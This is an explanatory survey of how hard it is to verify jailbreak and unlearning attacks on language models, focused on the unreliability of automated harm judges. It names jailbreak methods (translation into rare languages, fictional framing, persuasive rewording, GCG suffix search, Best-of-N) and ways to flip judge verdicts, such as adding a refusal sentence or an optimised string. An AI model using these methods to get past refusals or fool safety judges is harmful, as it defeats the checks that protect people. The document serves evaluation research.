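# How hard it is to verify that an attack on a language model succeeded: jailbreaks and unlearning

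## What counts as a successful attack, and why was success thought easy to check?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to whatever text a user gives it. Some of what a model learns in training could help someone do harm, so developers add safeguards. Two of these change the model itself, either by training it to decline certain requests or by trying to remove the dangerous knowledge. Researchers test both by attacking them.

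In refusal training, developers give the model examples of forbidden requests, each paired with a refusal, and adjust it until it refuses similar requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a change of settings, that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks using harmless requests. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse questions about mathematics, until it refused 95.5% of a set of grade-school word problems. Then they ran known jailbreaks on it. If the model refuses a problem before the attack and solves it afterwards, the jailbreak got past the refusal training.

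Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. One well-known attempt targeted the Harry Potter books. An attack on an unlearned model is any method that gets the knowledge back out, such as asking differently or training the model further. If the model could not name Harry's school after unlearning but can after the attack, the attack counts as successful.

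The judge decides which replies count as successful attacks. It can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model with grading instructions, or a person. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name is a little misleading, because a request counts as one success however many attempts it took.

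### The asymmetry argument

Computer security has a standard argument about why attacks are easier to establish than safety. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, put it in one line: "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse." Applied to a language model, it goes like this:

1. To call a model safe is to make a claim about every possible input: whatever a user types, the model will not produce the forbidden output.
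2. One input that does produce the forbidden output refutes the claim.
3. Nobody can confirm the claim by testing, because nobody can try every input.
4. A failed attack therefore leaves the claim standing without proving it. The next attack may work.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and they give a numerical example. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the test will nearly always look the same as it would for a system that never fails. An attacker who deliberately searches for a failure is much more likely to find one.

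The history of defences for image recognition supports this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack by planting a known weakness in a copy of the defence and running the same attack on the copy. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure against the original is only weak evidence that the defence works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team, a group of testers who search a model for flaws, finds none.

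Herley's argument rests on a premise he mentions almost in passing, that "we recognize a bad outcome when it occurs". Without it, he adds, the dispute is about something nobody can observe. The premise is reasonable for an emptied bank account. But step 2 depends on it completely, because an input refutes a safety claim only if the output really is forbidden, and somebody has to be able to tell whether it is.

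### Why images made it look easy

A bad outcome was easy to recognise with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a change too small to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture with high confidence. The canonical example, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), is a picture of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon.

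The test for success has two parts. Write *x* for the original picture, *y* for its true label, *x′* for the altered picture and *f* for the classifier. The attack succeeds if

- the distance between *x* and *x′* is at most some fixed bound ε (a typical rule allows no pixel to move by more than 8/255 of its range), and
- *f*(*x′*) is different from *y*.

A program can check both parts by measuring the distance, running the classifier and comparing two labels. Carlini and colleagues describe breaking such defences as "mechanistically verifiable" because scoring an attack only requires computing the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures, without any human judgement.

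That is nearly true, but the test assumes that a change within the bound leaves the picture's real category alone. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found cases where it does not in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within the bound could move it off the correct label. When they altered digits within that bound, the classifier's answers matched human labels for 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held throughout, but the digit had changed and the classifier's answer had not, which the mechanical test counts as successful resistance.

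In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued more broadly that most papers on defences studied abstract "toy games" with no connection to any specific security concern. For the asymmetry argument, this suggests that success was easy to check because researchers had narrowed the problem until a program could score it.

### What changes with open-ended text

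Neither half of the image test applies to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this the central point of their position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first circulated in 2025. They argue that research on attacking and defending models now deals with problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the image problems, and that even the image problems remain largely unsolved after a decade. They list seven difficulties and examine six research areas. Research on unlearning faces every difficulty except that of reproducing results, and research on jailbreaks faces every one except that of saying where one piece of training data ends and another begins.

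Attacks on image classifiers had to keep the picture looking like the original, because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting way to make a classifier output "dog". A harmful reply from a language model is unwelcome whatever the request looked like, so researchers let the attacker type anything, and often let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. This freedom allows trivial successes, such as pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it. The output would be harmful but would reveal nothing new about the model. Rando and colleagues see no agreed rule for excluding such cases. The freedom also makes strong attacks harder to search for, because a program has no smooth quantity to increase, as it had with images. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found the best attacks.

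Jailbreaks have no success criterion as clear as a classifier's wrong label, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched replies for set phrases, and later ones mostly had another language model judge them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found that the criterion varied between papers. Some groups checked whether the reply opened with a prescribed phrase, another used a trained classifier, and another judged the replies by hand, so their success rates are hard to compare.

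Checking only whether the model refused was at best a rough test of whether an attack succeeded, and developers have since made it less reliable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer some sensitive requests in general terms while leaving out usable detail. During training, each reply earned a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A reply that clearly broke the rules therefore earned nothing, however helpful it was, and a safe but unhelpful reply earned little. As a result, the model often answers such requests without refusing or giving usable detail. A judge that treats every non-refusal as a successful attack will wrongly count these replies as safeguard failures.

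The definition of unlearning has lost even more of its original precision. Unlearning began as the task of removing one data point's influence, so that nobody could tell the resulting model from one that had never trained on that point. Exact solutions exist for traditional classifiers. With language models, the target became a whole topic, such as bioweapons or the plot of a series of novels. Topics have no clear boundaries, and a developer may want to remove knowledge of bioweapons but keep knowledge of virology. Training a second model without the topic, for comparison, costs too much. A model's failure to produce a fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone, because several studies cited by Rando and colleagues show that the model may still hold it in its weights, the numbers set during training.

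One reply that Rando and colleagues consider is that jailbreaks should be the simpler problem, since a model should never explain how to build explosives, whereas an image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole but not for cats. They answer that the same knowledge can be worded in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another reply is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which are messier to evaluate. This seems right, but it doesn't answer their complaint, because researchers can work on a worthwhile problem and still be unable to tell whether they are making progress. The paper's larger weakness is that it argues from cases, which show that evaluations of language models can go wrong in many ways but not how often they do.

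### Three gaps

For jailbreaks and unlearning, the trouble comes down to three places where a counted success can part company with a real one.

A judge may label a harmless reply as harmful. Researchers want to know whether the reply meets the true criterion for success, which the judge only approximates.

A reply may also look harmful but be useless, because confident, detailed instructions on a forbidden subject can be wrong. Checking whether a weapon design would work takes expertise that most human judges lack, and it is unclear whether language models have enough of it to do better. Nikolić and colleagues chose mathematics for their experiment because answers in mathematics are easy to check.

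With unlearning, a right answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model retained the knowledge. An unlearned model will guess the correct answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time. It may also know the answer from another source. Rando and colleagues observe, in discussing a related problem, that a model could know much of the plot of Harry Potter from Wikipedia pages and reviews without having trained on the books. Sometimes the test itself gives the model the knowledge it is supposed to detect.

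### One example, or a rate

How much these gaps matter depends on what the attack is meant to prove. "This model can be made to do mathematics again" is an existence claim, and one worked answer proves it if a competent person has checked the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism. Red teamers often want an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour that developers can examine and fix, and aren't trying to measure anything. Rando and colleagues also accept that showing users can manipulate a model into harmful output is worthwhile, even if nobody can say precisely how harmful the output is.

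Establishing an attack success rate (ASR) takes different evidence from showing that a single attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores an ASR of 65% on a model where an older one scores 40%. The new method clearly did better on that test. To say that it is better in general, the team has to infer from the requests it tried to requests it did not try, and has to show that both numbers measure the same thing and that the thing is worth measuring. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. The difference means little if the researchers followed one group for two years and the other for three. Reading a single jailbroken reply, however carefully, cannot rule out that sort of mistake. The judge has to be reliable over hundreds of replies, and to rank attacks it must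 not favour one over another.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the difference, and the results complicate the idea that failed attacks prove little. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts or to half that many. If the tester runs 520 prompts and sees no harmful reply, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. A single harmful reply among the 520 still raises those odds, by a factor of about 7, because even the safer model would be expected to produce two or three. If the choice is instead between a rate of one in 10,000 and half that, the same clean result shifts the odds by less than 3%, while one harmful reply nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. Step 4 of the asymmetry argument is therefore strong for rare harms but weak for frequent ones.

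If a harmful output is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence about whether the model can produce it at all, however many prompts the tester runs. A failure that the tester can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, where ε is now the probability that the testing procedure reports a harmful output when there is none. The odds rise a hundredfold if ε is one in a hundred, but only fourfold if it is one in four, which is far too little to refute the claim that the model lacks the capability.

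## How often do automated judges get it wrong?

The false-alarm probability ε depends mostly on the judge. A paper on jailbreaks may evaluate thousands of replies, and a program judges nearly all of them. Researchers who compared such programs with human readers found very different rates of agreement. One classifier agreed with people on 90% of replies in one 2026 study and on roughly half in another.

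### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge, a keyword judge, searches a reply for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This takes almost no computing power and always gives the same verdict on the same text. But the judge checks nothing else, so it also counts nonsense and off-topic replies as successes. It can also miss successes, because a model sometimes apologises before complying. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which a keyword judge gave one persuasion-based attack a success rate of zero on every model. A more elaborate judge put the same attack's success rate as high as 43%, even on OpenAI's GPT models.

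Developers train a classifier by collecting replies that people have labelled harmful or harmless and adjusting a model, usually a language model, until its verdicts match the labels. Two well-known classifiers are Meta's Llama Guard and the one that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for testing attacks. Classifiers tend to make mistakes on text unlike their training examples, and jailbreaks often produce strange text. One team cited by Chouldechova and colleagues found that its classifier had flagged replies containing only control markers, and had to filter them out. Classifiers can also be too lenient. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) rejected Llama-Guard-3 as a second judge because others had reported that it misses many successful jailbreaks.

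To use a general language model as the judge, the tester gives it the request, the reply and grading instructions, and asks for either a yes or no or a score. The tester can change the criterion just by rewriting the instructions, but the model may not follow them.

In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 20 judges and metrics of all three kinds. They called a reply harmful only if it contained something unsafe that was relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. For each request they assembled four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. The harmless replies were refusals or warnings, answers to a different request, one that repeated the request, and one that agreed to help and then stopped. A judge got points for rating the harmful replies above the harmless ones. The best existing judge scored 0.823 out of 1.

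The prompted models had particular trouble with replies that said only "Sure, here is", which they rated as too harmful even when instructed not to. ROUGE and METEOR, two older measures that compare a text's wording with a reference answer, did better than the existing model judges. The benchmark favored these measures because its off-topic replies were reference answers to unrelated requests, which shared few words with the right reference and so were easy to detect by overlap. Outside a benchmark, a tester seldom has a harmful reference answer to compare with.

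### Different judges, different winners

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how far the choice of judge moves a published result. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 requests from an older collection called AdvBench. They then scored the replies in three ways:

- a keyword list;
- a classifier trained on pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness;
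- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, following the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme from 2024. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply gets the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

The table shows the share of the 150 request-model pairs that each procedure counted as successful. The keyword figures for the second and third attacks are averages of the published results for the three models.

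| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages rare in training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack puts the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. It ranked first of eight attacks when judged by the keyword list and by the classifier, but last when judged by the prompted model. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor an answer. The model had apparently treated translation as the task.

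Prompted models are not always the strictest judges. Of the attacks that used the fictional framing, the prompted model counted more than a third as successes, while the classifier counted none.

The three procedures also differed in which replies they judged. Several attacks produced more than one reply per request. The keyword list passed a request if any reply lacked a refusal phrase, the prompted model's highest score counted, and the classifier scored only one reply, which another model had selected. This difference could explain part of the classifier's disagreement with the other two judges. It can't explain the drop from 96.0% with the keyword list to 2.7% with the prompted model, because the prompted model also scored every reply and still passed only four of 150 cases.

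Nobody had checked the Qwen3-30B judge against human labels, and one of its results looks suspicious. The same model wrote the rewordings for the persuasion attack and then, as the judge, gave all 50 of Vicuna's replies to that attack the maximum score.

In a follow-up experiment without a jailbreak, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unaltered, and counted a request as broken if any reply was judged a success. This measure is called best-of-K success, here with K = 100. The rate was 100% by the keyword list, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the prompted model and about 42% by their own informal reading. Some of the replies judged successful were incoherent text containing words from the request. Still, all three judges had counted zero successes when Llama 2 answered each unaltered request just once, so if the informal reading is roughly right, repetition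 alone broke many refusals.

They also showed that the ranking of two attacks can flip even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, with the prompted model as judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially beat the fictional framing by 64% to 32%. When the team gave the fictional framing five replies per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the fictional framing won by 66% to 16%.

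Changing the judge can also change which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a table by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who attacked two Anthropic models. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge built on an OpenAI model, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A difference in strictness alone can't explain this pattern, because a more lenient judge would have raised both figures, and here one rose by 40 points while the other fell by four. The judges must have reacted differently to something in how the two models write. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed something similar with an older model, Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of responding safely that both of their judges often mistook for harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. The reversal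 comes from one of several settings in the original table, so it shows that such reversals happen but gives little indication of how common they are.

None of these comparisons shows which judge was right, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Two judges may disagree because one made a mistake or because they define success differently. To count mistakes, someone has to label the replies independently.

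### Comparing judges with human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with existing human labels. The study appeared in June 2026, and its sole author works at a company called Veyon Solutions. Gao took 596 replies that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority view as correct. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general models with a short set of grading instructions.

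A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that are actually harmful, so low precision means many false alarms. Its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags, so low recall means many misses. Gao's published figures imply that people had called about 270 of the 596 replies harmful, or 45%. The last column shows the share of replies each judge called harmful, calculated using that count.

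| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Replies called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the measured success rate for the same 596 replies would range from 3% to 53%, compared with 45% when humans judged them. The classifier overestimated the rate because it missed only about seven harmful replies but flagged about 52 harmless ones. The prompted models underestimated it by a much larger margin. Labeling every reply harmless would have been correct 55% of the time, barely worse than Qwen2.5-3B.

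A judge with low recall misses successful attacks, so it makes attacks look weaker and defences look stronger than they are. Discussions of judge error are mostly about inflated success rates, but underestimating success is arguably worse for someone deciding whether to release a model. The keyword judge that found no successes for the persuasion attack may have made this mistake.

Gao also took replies that each judge had correctly called harmful and, without changing the harmful text, added harmless text around it, such as friendly remarks or a statement that the material was fictional. At least one such addition changed the verdict in 57% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and all 16 cases for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a single sentence of refusal at the start changed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, depending on the judge. Real jailbreaks also produce replies in which the model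 declines and then helps anyway, so this error can occur without anyone trying to fool the judge.

The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases. But a program that used the classifier's weights to search for a string of characters to append flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts. An attacker with no access to the classifier couldn't do this directly, but a research team that lets its attack search for whatever scores well with an open classifier might do something similar by accident.

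To check that the added text had not made the replies harmless, two people independently read 80 of the flipped ones. They agreed on 75, and a review found that the other five still contained the harmful material. In two of those five, the refusal sentence had misled a human reader too.

The low recall figures warrant some caution. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, which told the models to be strict and to answer in one word. The models had at most about seven billion parameters and ran in compressed form on a single graphics card. Many research groups use much larger judges, and this experiment doesn't show how many harmful replies those would miss. The test may also have favored the classifier, because its developers had assembled the replies and labels to validate it.

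### A result close to chance

The bleakest results come from a larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers suspected that developers validate judges on the wrong material. A judge may do well on ordinary harmful and harmless text but fail on the distorted output that attacks produce, on the style of an unfamiliar model, or on a subject such as propaganda, where harm is harder to recognise than in a description of violence.

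They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five methods of attack, chosen partly for how much each one relies on a judge:

- **Direct prompting** sends the request unaltered, here several times over.
- **PAIR** has a second language model reword the request.
- **GCG** searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.
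- **GCG-REINFORCE** runs a similar search but uses a judge's verdicts to guide it.
- **Best-of-N** sends many slightly garbled copies of the request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful.

The attacks produced too many replies for people to read, so the team first ran StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge on all of them and kept only those it scored above 0.5. People then labelled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

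The team then tested four other judges on the labelled replies: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. All four were trained for this task, so the study doesn't cover a general model given grading instructions. For the main test, the team selected 2,746 replies, taking equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The paper's text gives the judges' average accuracy as 57%, but a figure caption gives 53%.

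Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall, and accuracy also varied considerably between requests.

A judge can be inaccurate simply because its pass mark is in the wrong place. The researchers tested for this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge gets 1 and a guessing judge gets 0.5, wherever the pass mark lies. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Moving the pass mark would not have made JailJudge accurate, because its scores barely separated harmful replies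 from harmless ones.

These errors changed which attack looked best. By the judge's count, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks on Gemma-3-1B. It had the lowest after the researchers discounted each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had found harmless. An attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge as many chances to make a mistake. The researchers found that a single flagged reply from Best-of-N was weak evidence that the attack had worked, and recommended collecting several flagged replies for each request.

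According to the human labels, replies did not become more harmful as an attack's search went on. The judges' scores did not rise steadily either. This may be partly because StrongREJECT had already filtered out most refusals, so the early replies that remained were ones in which the attack had worked or seemed to have worked.

The paper contradicts itself about its data. It gives counts of 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but percentages of 78% harmful and 22% harmless. Since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper also reports that the number of replies fell with each step up the scale from 1 to 5, so levels 3 to 5 together could hold at most 60% of the replies, which rules out 78% as the harmful share. Most likely, people found only 22% of the replies harmful, and StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the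 replies it flagged. That would be worse than the coin flip in the paper's title, but it applies to this collection, in which some attacks had sampled very heavily, and not to StrongREJECT in general.

### Why the two studies disagree

The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on Gao's set but close to 50% accurate on Schwinn and colleagues' set. The difference probably comes mainly from the StrongREJECT filter. Gao's set had not been filtered by another judge, while Schwinn and colleagues removed every reply that StrongREJECT rated harmless, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The harmless replies that remained were ones StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and another judge may well make the same mistakes. If the HarmBench classifier had agreed with StrongREJECT about every reply, it would have flagged all of them and scored exactly 50% on the balanced set. A score near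 50% is therefore to be expected if the two judges share most of their mistakes, and doesn't mean that either is guessing in general.

The filter also kept human readers from seeing the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot measure how many harmful replies judges overlook across all of a model's output.

This makes "coin flip" a poor description of how judges do on ordinary output, but the finding still matters. Suppose an attack draws 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals, 50 are harmful and 50 only look harmful. A judge that clears the refusals and flags the other 100 is right 95% of the time, but half of the successes it reports are false. A success rate counts only flagged replies as successes, and Schwinn and colleagues examined those replies.

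The two sets of labels may also follow different definitions. Gao used the labels that HarmBench's developers had collected for validating this same classifier. Schwinn and colleagues wrote their own scale, on which the line between harmless and harmful is hard to place. Level 2, which counts as harmless, includes replies that engage with the request but give incomplete information, while level 3, which counts as harmful, includes replies with incomplete instructions. A judge trained to draw the line elsewhere would be marked wrong for following its training. The scale also measured willingness to comply, so a wrong answer given willingly still counted as harmful. Requiring correct content would have increased the number of false alarms.

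The models and attacks also differed, and the published results are not enough to separate these causes. But both studies suggest that a judge's accuracy varies with the replies it grades, which new attacks keep changing.

### Agreement between judges

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often run a second automated judge and report how often the two agree. For example, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, which proposes a defence, re-scored its results with a second language model, found agreement of 92% to 95%, and concluded that the choice of judge had not produced its results. But the first judge had labelled 98% to 100% of the replies harmless. When one judge labels almost every reply harmless, the agreement rate is roughly the share of replies that the other judge labels harmless, which was 93% to 96%. Such a test has too few harmful replies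 to show whether either judge can detect them.

Schwinn and colleagues tested directly whether agreement predicts correctness. If *p* is the fraction of judges that call a reply harmful, their concordance score is

1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The agreement score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split gives about 0.19. The researchers averaged this score for each of the 100 requests, compared it with the judges' average accuracy on that request, and found no reliable connection. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much, because the averages still did not clearly match up with the human ratings.

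The judges seem to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them make. In another test, Schwinn and colleagues set one judge aside and picked out the replies that exactly one of the other three had judged correctly. If the judges made mistakes independently, the fourth should have been as accurate on these replies as on any others. It was right only 34% to 45% of the time, depending on the judge. On the replies that all three others had got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%.

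These were older classifiers, and newer judges might agree more closely. The evidence from the second half of 2026 is mixed, and most of it concerns tests other than jailbreaks. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the same 3,534 answers from medical chatbots were safe or unsafe. They agreed on 67% of the answers, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-5.4-nano marked the answer unsafe and Claude Sonnet 5 marked it safe (1,147 answers, compared with 15 the other way round).

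The gap between the judges was 54 percentage points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash and under five points for answers from Grok 4.3. This unevenness affects comparisons between models, whereas a constant difference in strictness would shift every model's result by the same amount. After a change to the chatbots' instructions, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 24.7 points as scored by one judge and 13.1 points as scored by the other.

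In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of a guardrail against jailbreaks, four judges re-scored the same stored replies. All four found an effect in the same direction, but the success rates varied with the judge, and the paper warns against comparing them with rates from studies that used a different judge. A finding that some change made a model safer may therefore hold under a new judge even if the measured size of the improvement changes.

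Changing the judge can also change how models rank. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined leaderboards for general answer quality and found that changing the judge reordered about a fifth to a quarter of model pairs, mostly in the middle of the table. In one comparison, the only judge to rank a Gemini model above its rival was Gemini. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of whether AI agents misuse add-on tools, compared three judges and found broadly the same order of models under each. The judges were supposed to inspect the files that an agent had left behind, but one judge gave a verdict without opening any files in 64.5% of its completed runs.

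Automated judges agreed most closely in *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), which tests how well models recognise risks in physical surroundings. Replacing the GPT-5 judge with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini-3.7-Flash changed no model's score by more than 1.5 percentage points, and the only models that changed rank had been within two points of each other. The judges had a reference answer and fixed criteria for each item, so they had much less to decide than jailbreak judges, which usually have neither. The judges were compared only with each other, so the comparison would not have revealed a mistake that all three made.

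## How does judge error turn into an inflated success rate?

Simple arithmetic can predict how much a judge's mistakes change a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues set it out using *J* for the judge and *s* for the true criterion, which they treat as the verdict an ideal expert would give, for instance on whether a reply breaks a company's written policy. Researchers usually can't observe *s* directly.

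A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A keyword judge would apply that definition perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. The arithmetic below assumes that *s* is sensible and covers only what happens when *J* departs from it.

### The error formula

Suppose an attack draws one reply to each request. Let α be the true success rate, the share of replies that *s* would call harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for the judge's recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags. On average, the measured success rate is then

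TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term counts harmful replies that the judge catches, and the second counts harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to two systems that are equally easy to break. Both have a true rate of 0.50, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Only one pair of error rates per system fits those figures:

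| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge's errors are mostly missed harmful replies on system A and mostly false alarms on system B. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that B was 14 points less safe than A. The judge's accuracy is the same on both systems, so reporting it would not have exposed the problem.

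Besides the trouble judges had with Claude 2.1's way of responding safely, there are several reasons to expect error rates to vary like this. HarmBench reports that measured success fell as models wrote longer replies. A harmful passage does not normally become harmless because more text follows it, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate depends on length. They also cite evidence that models used as judges favour their own writing. Attacks that append nonsense strings may also confuse the target model into making things up, which some judges tend to count as success.

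Judge error inflates a success rate only when false alarms outnumber misses. The safer the model, the more harmless replies there are to misjudge, so inflation is worst for the safest models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that its panel of automated judges flags 37.9% of safe replies and misses 16.4% of hazardous ones. If those rates held for every model, one that gave a hazardous reply 1% of the time would score about 38%, and one that did so 10% of the time would score about 42%, so a tenfold difference in the true rate would shift the score by only about four points. The two kinds of error would cancel out at a true rate of about 70%, and above that the benchmark would understate the success rate.

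MLCommons accepted many false alarms to keep misses down, and this panel had the best balance between the two of the panels MLCommons tested. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference system scored by the same judges, which offsets some of the error to the extent that the judges make the same mistakes on both. MLCommons warns in the benchmark's documentation that the mistakes may differ and that readers should not treat the absolute rates as precise.

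### Working backwards to the true rate

Someone who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula around:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B. Statisticians use this method to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges in general, with the two error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled replies.

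The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is above its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two are close, the formula divides by a small number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. The MLCommons estimate is already sensitive to errors in the FPR. A measured rate of 45% corrects to about 16%, but the corrected figure would be 24% if the real FPR were five points lower than estimated and 5% if it were five points higher.

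Error rates measured on one model can be reused for another only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. In the example above, the rates differ, and correcting system B with the error rates from system A gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73. The two equally safe systems would then appear 23 points apart instead of 14, so using another system's error rates can be worse than making no correction.

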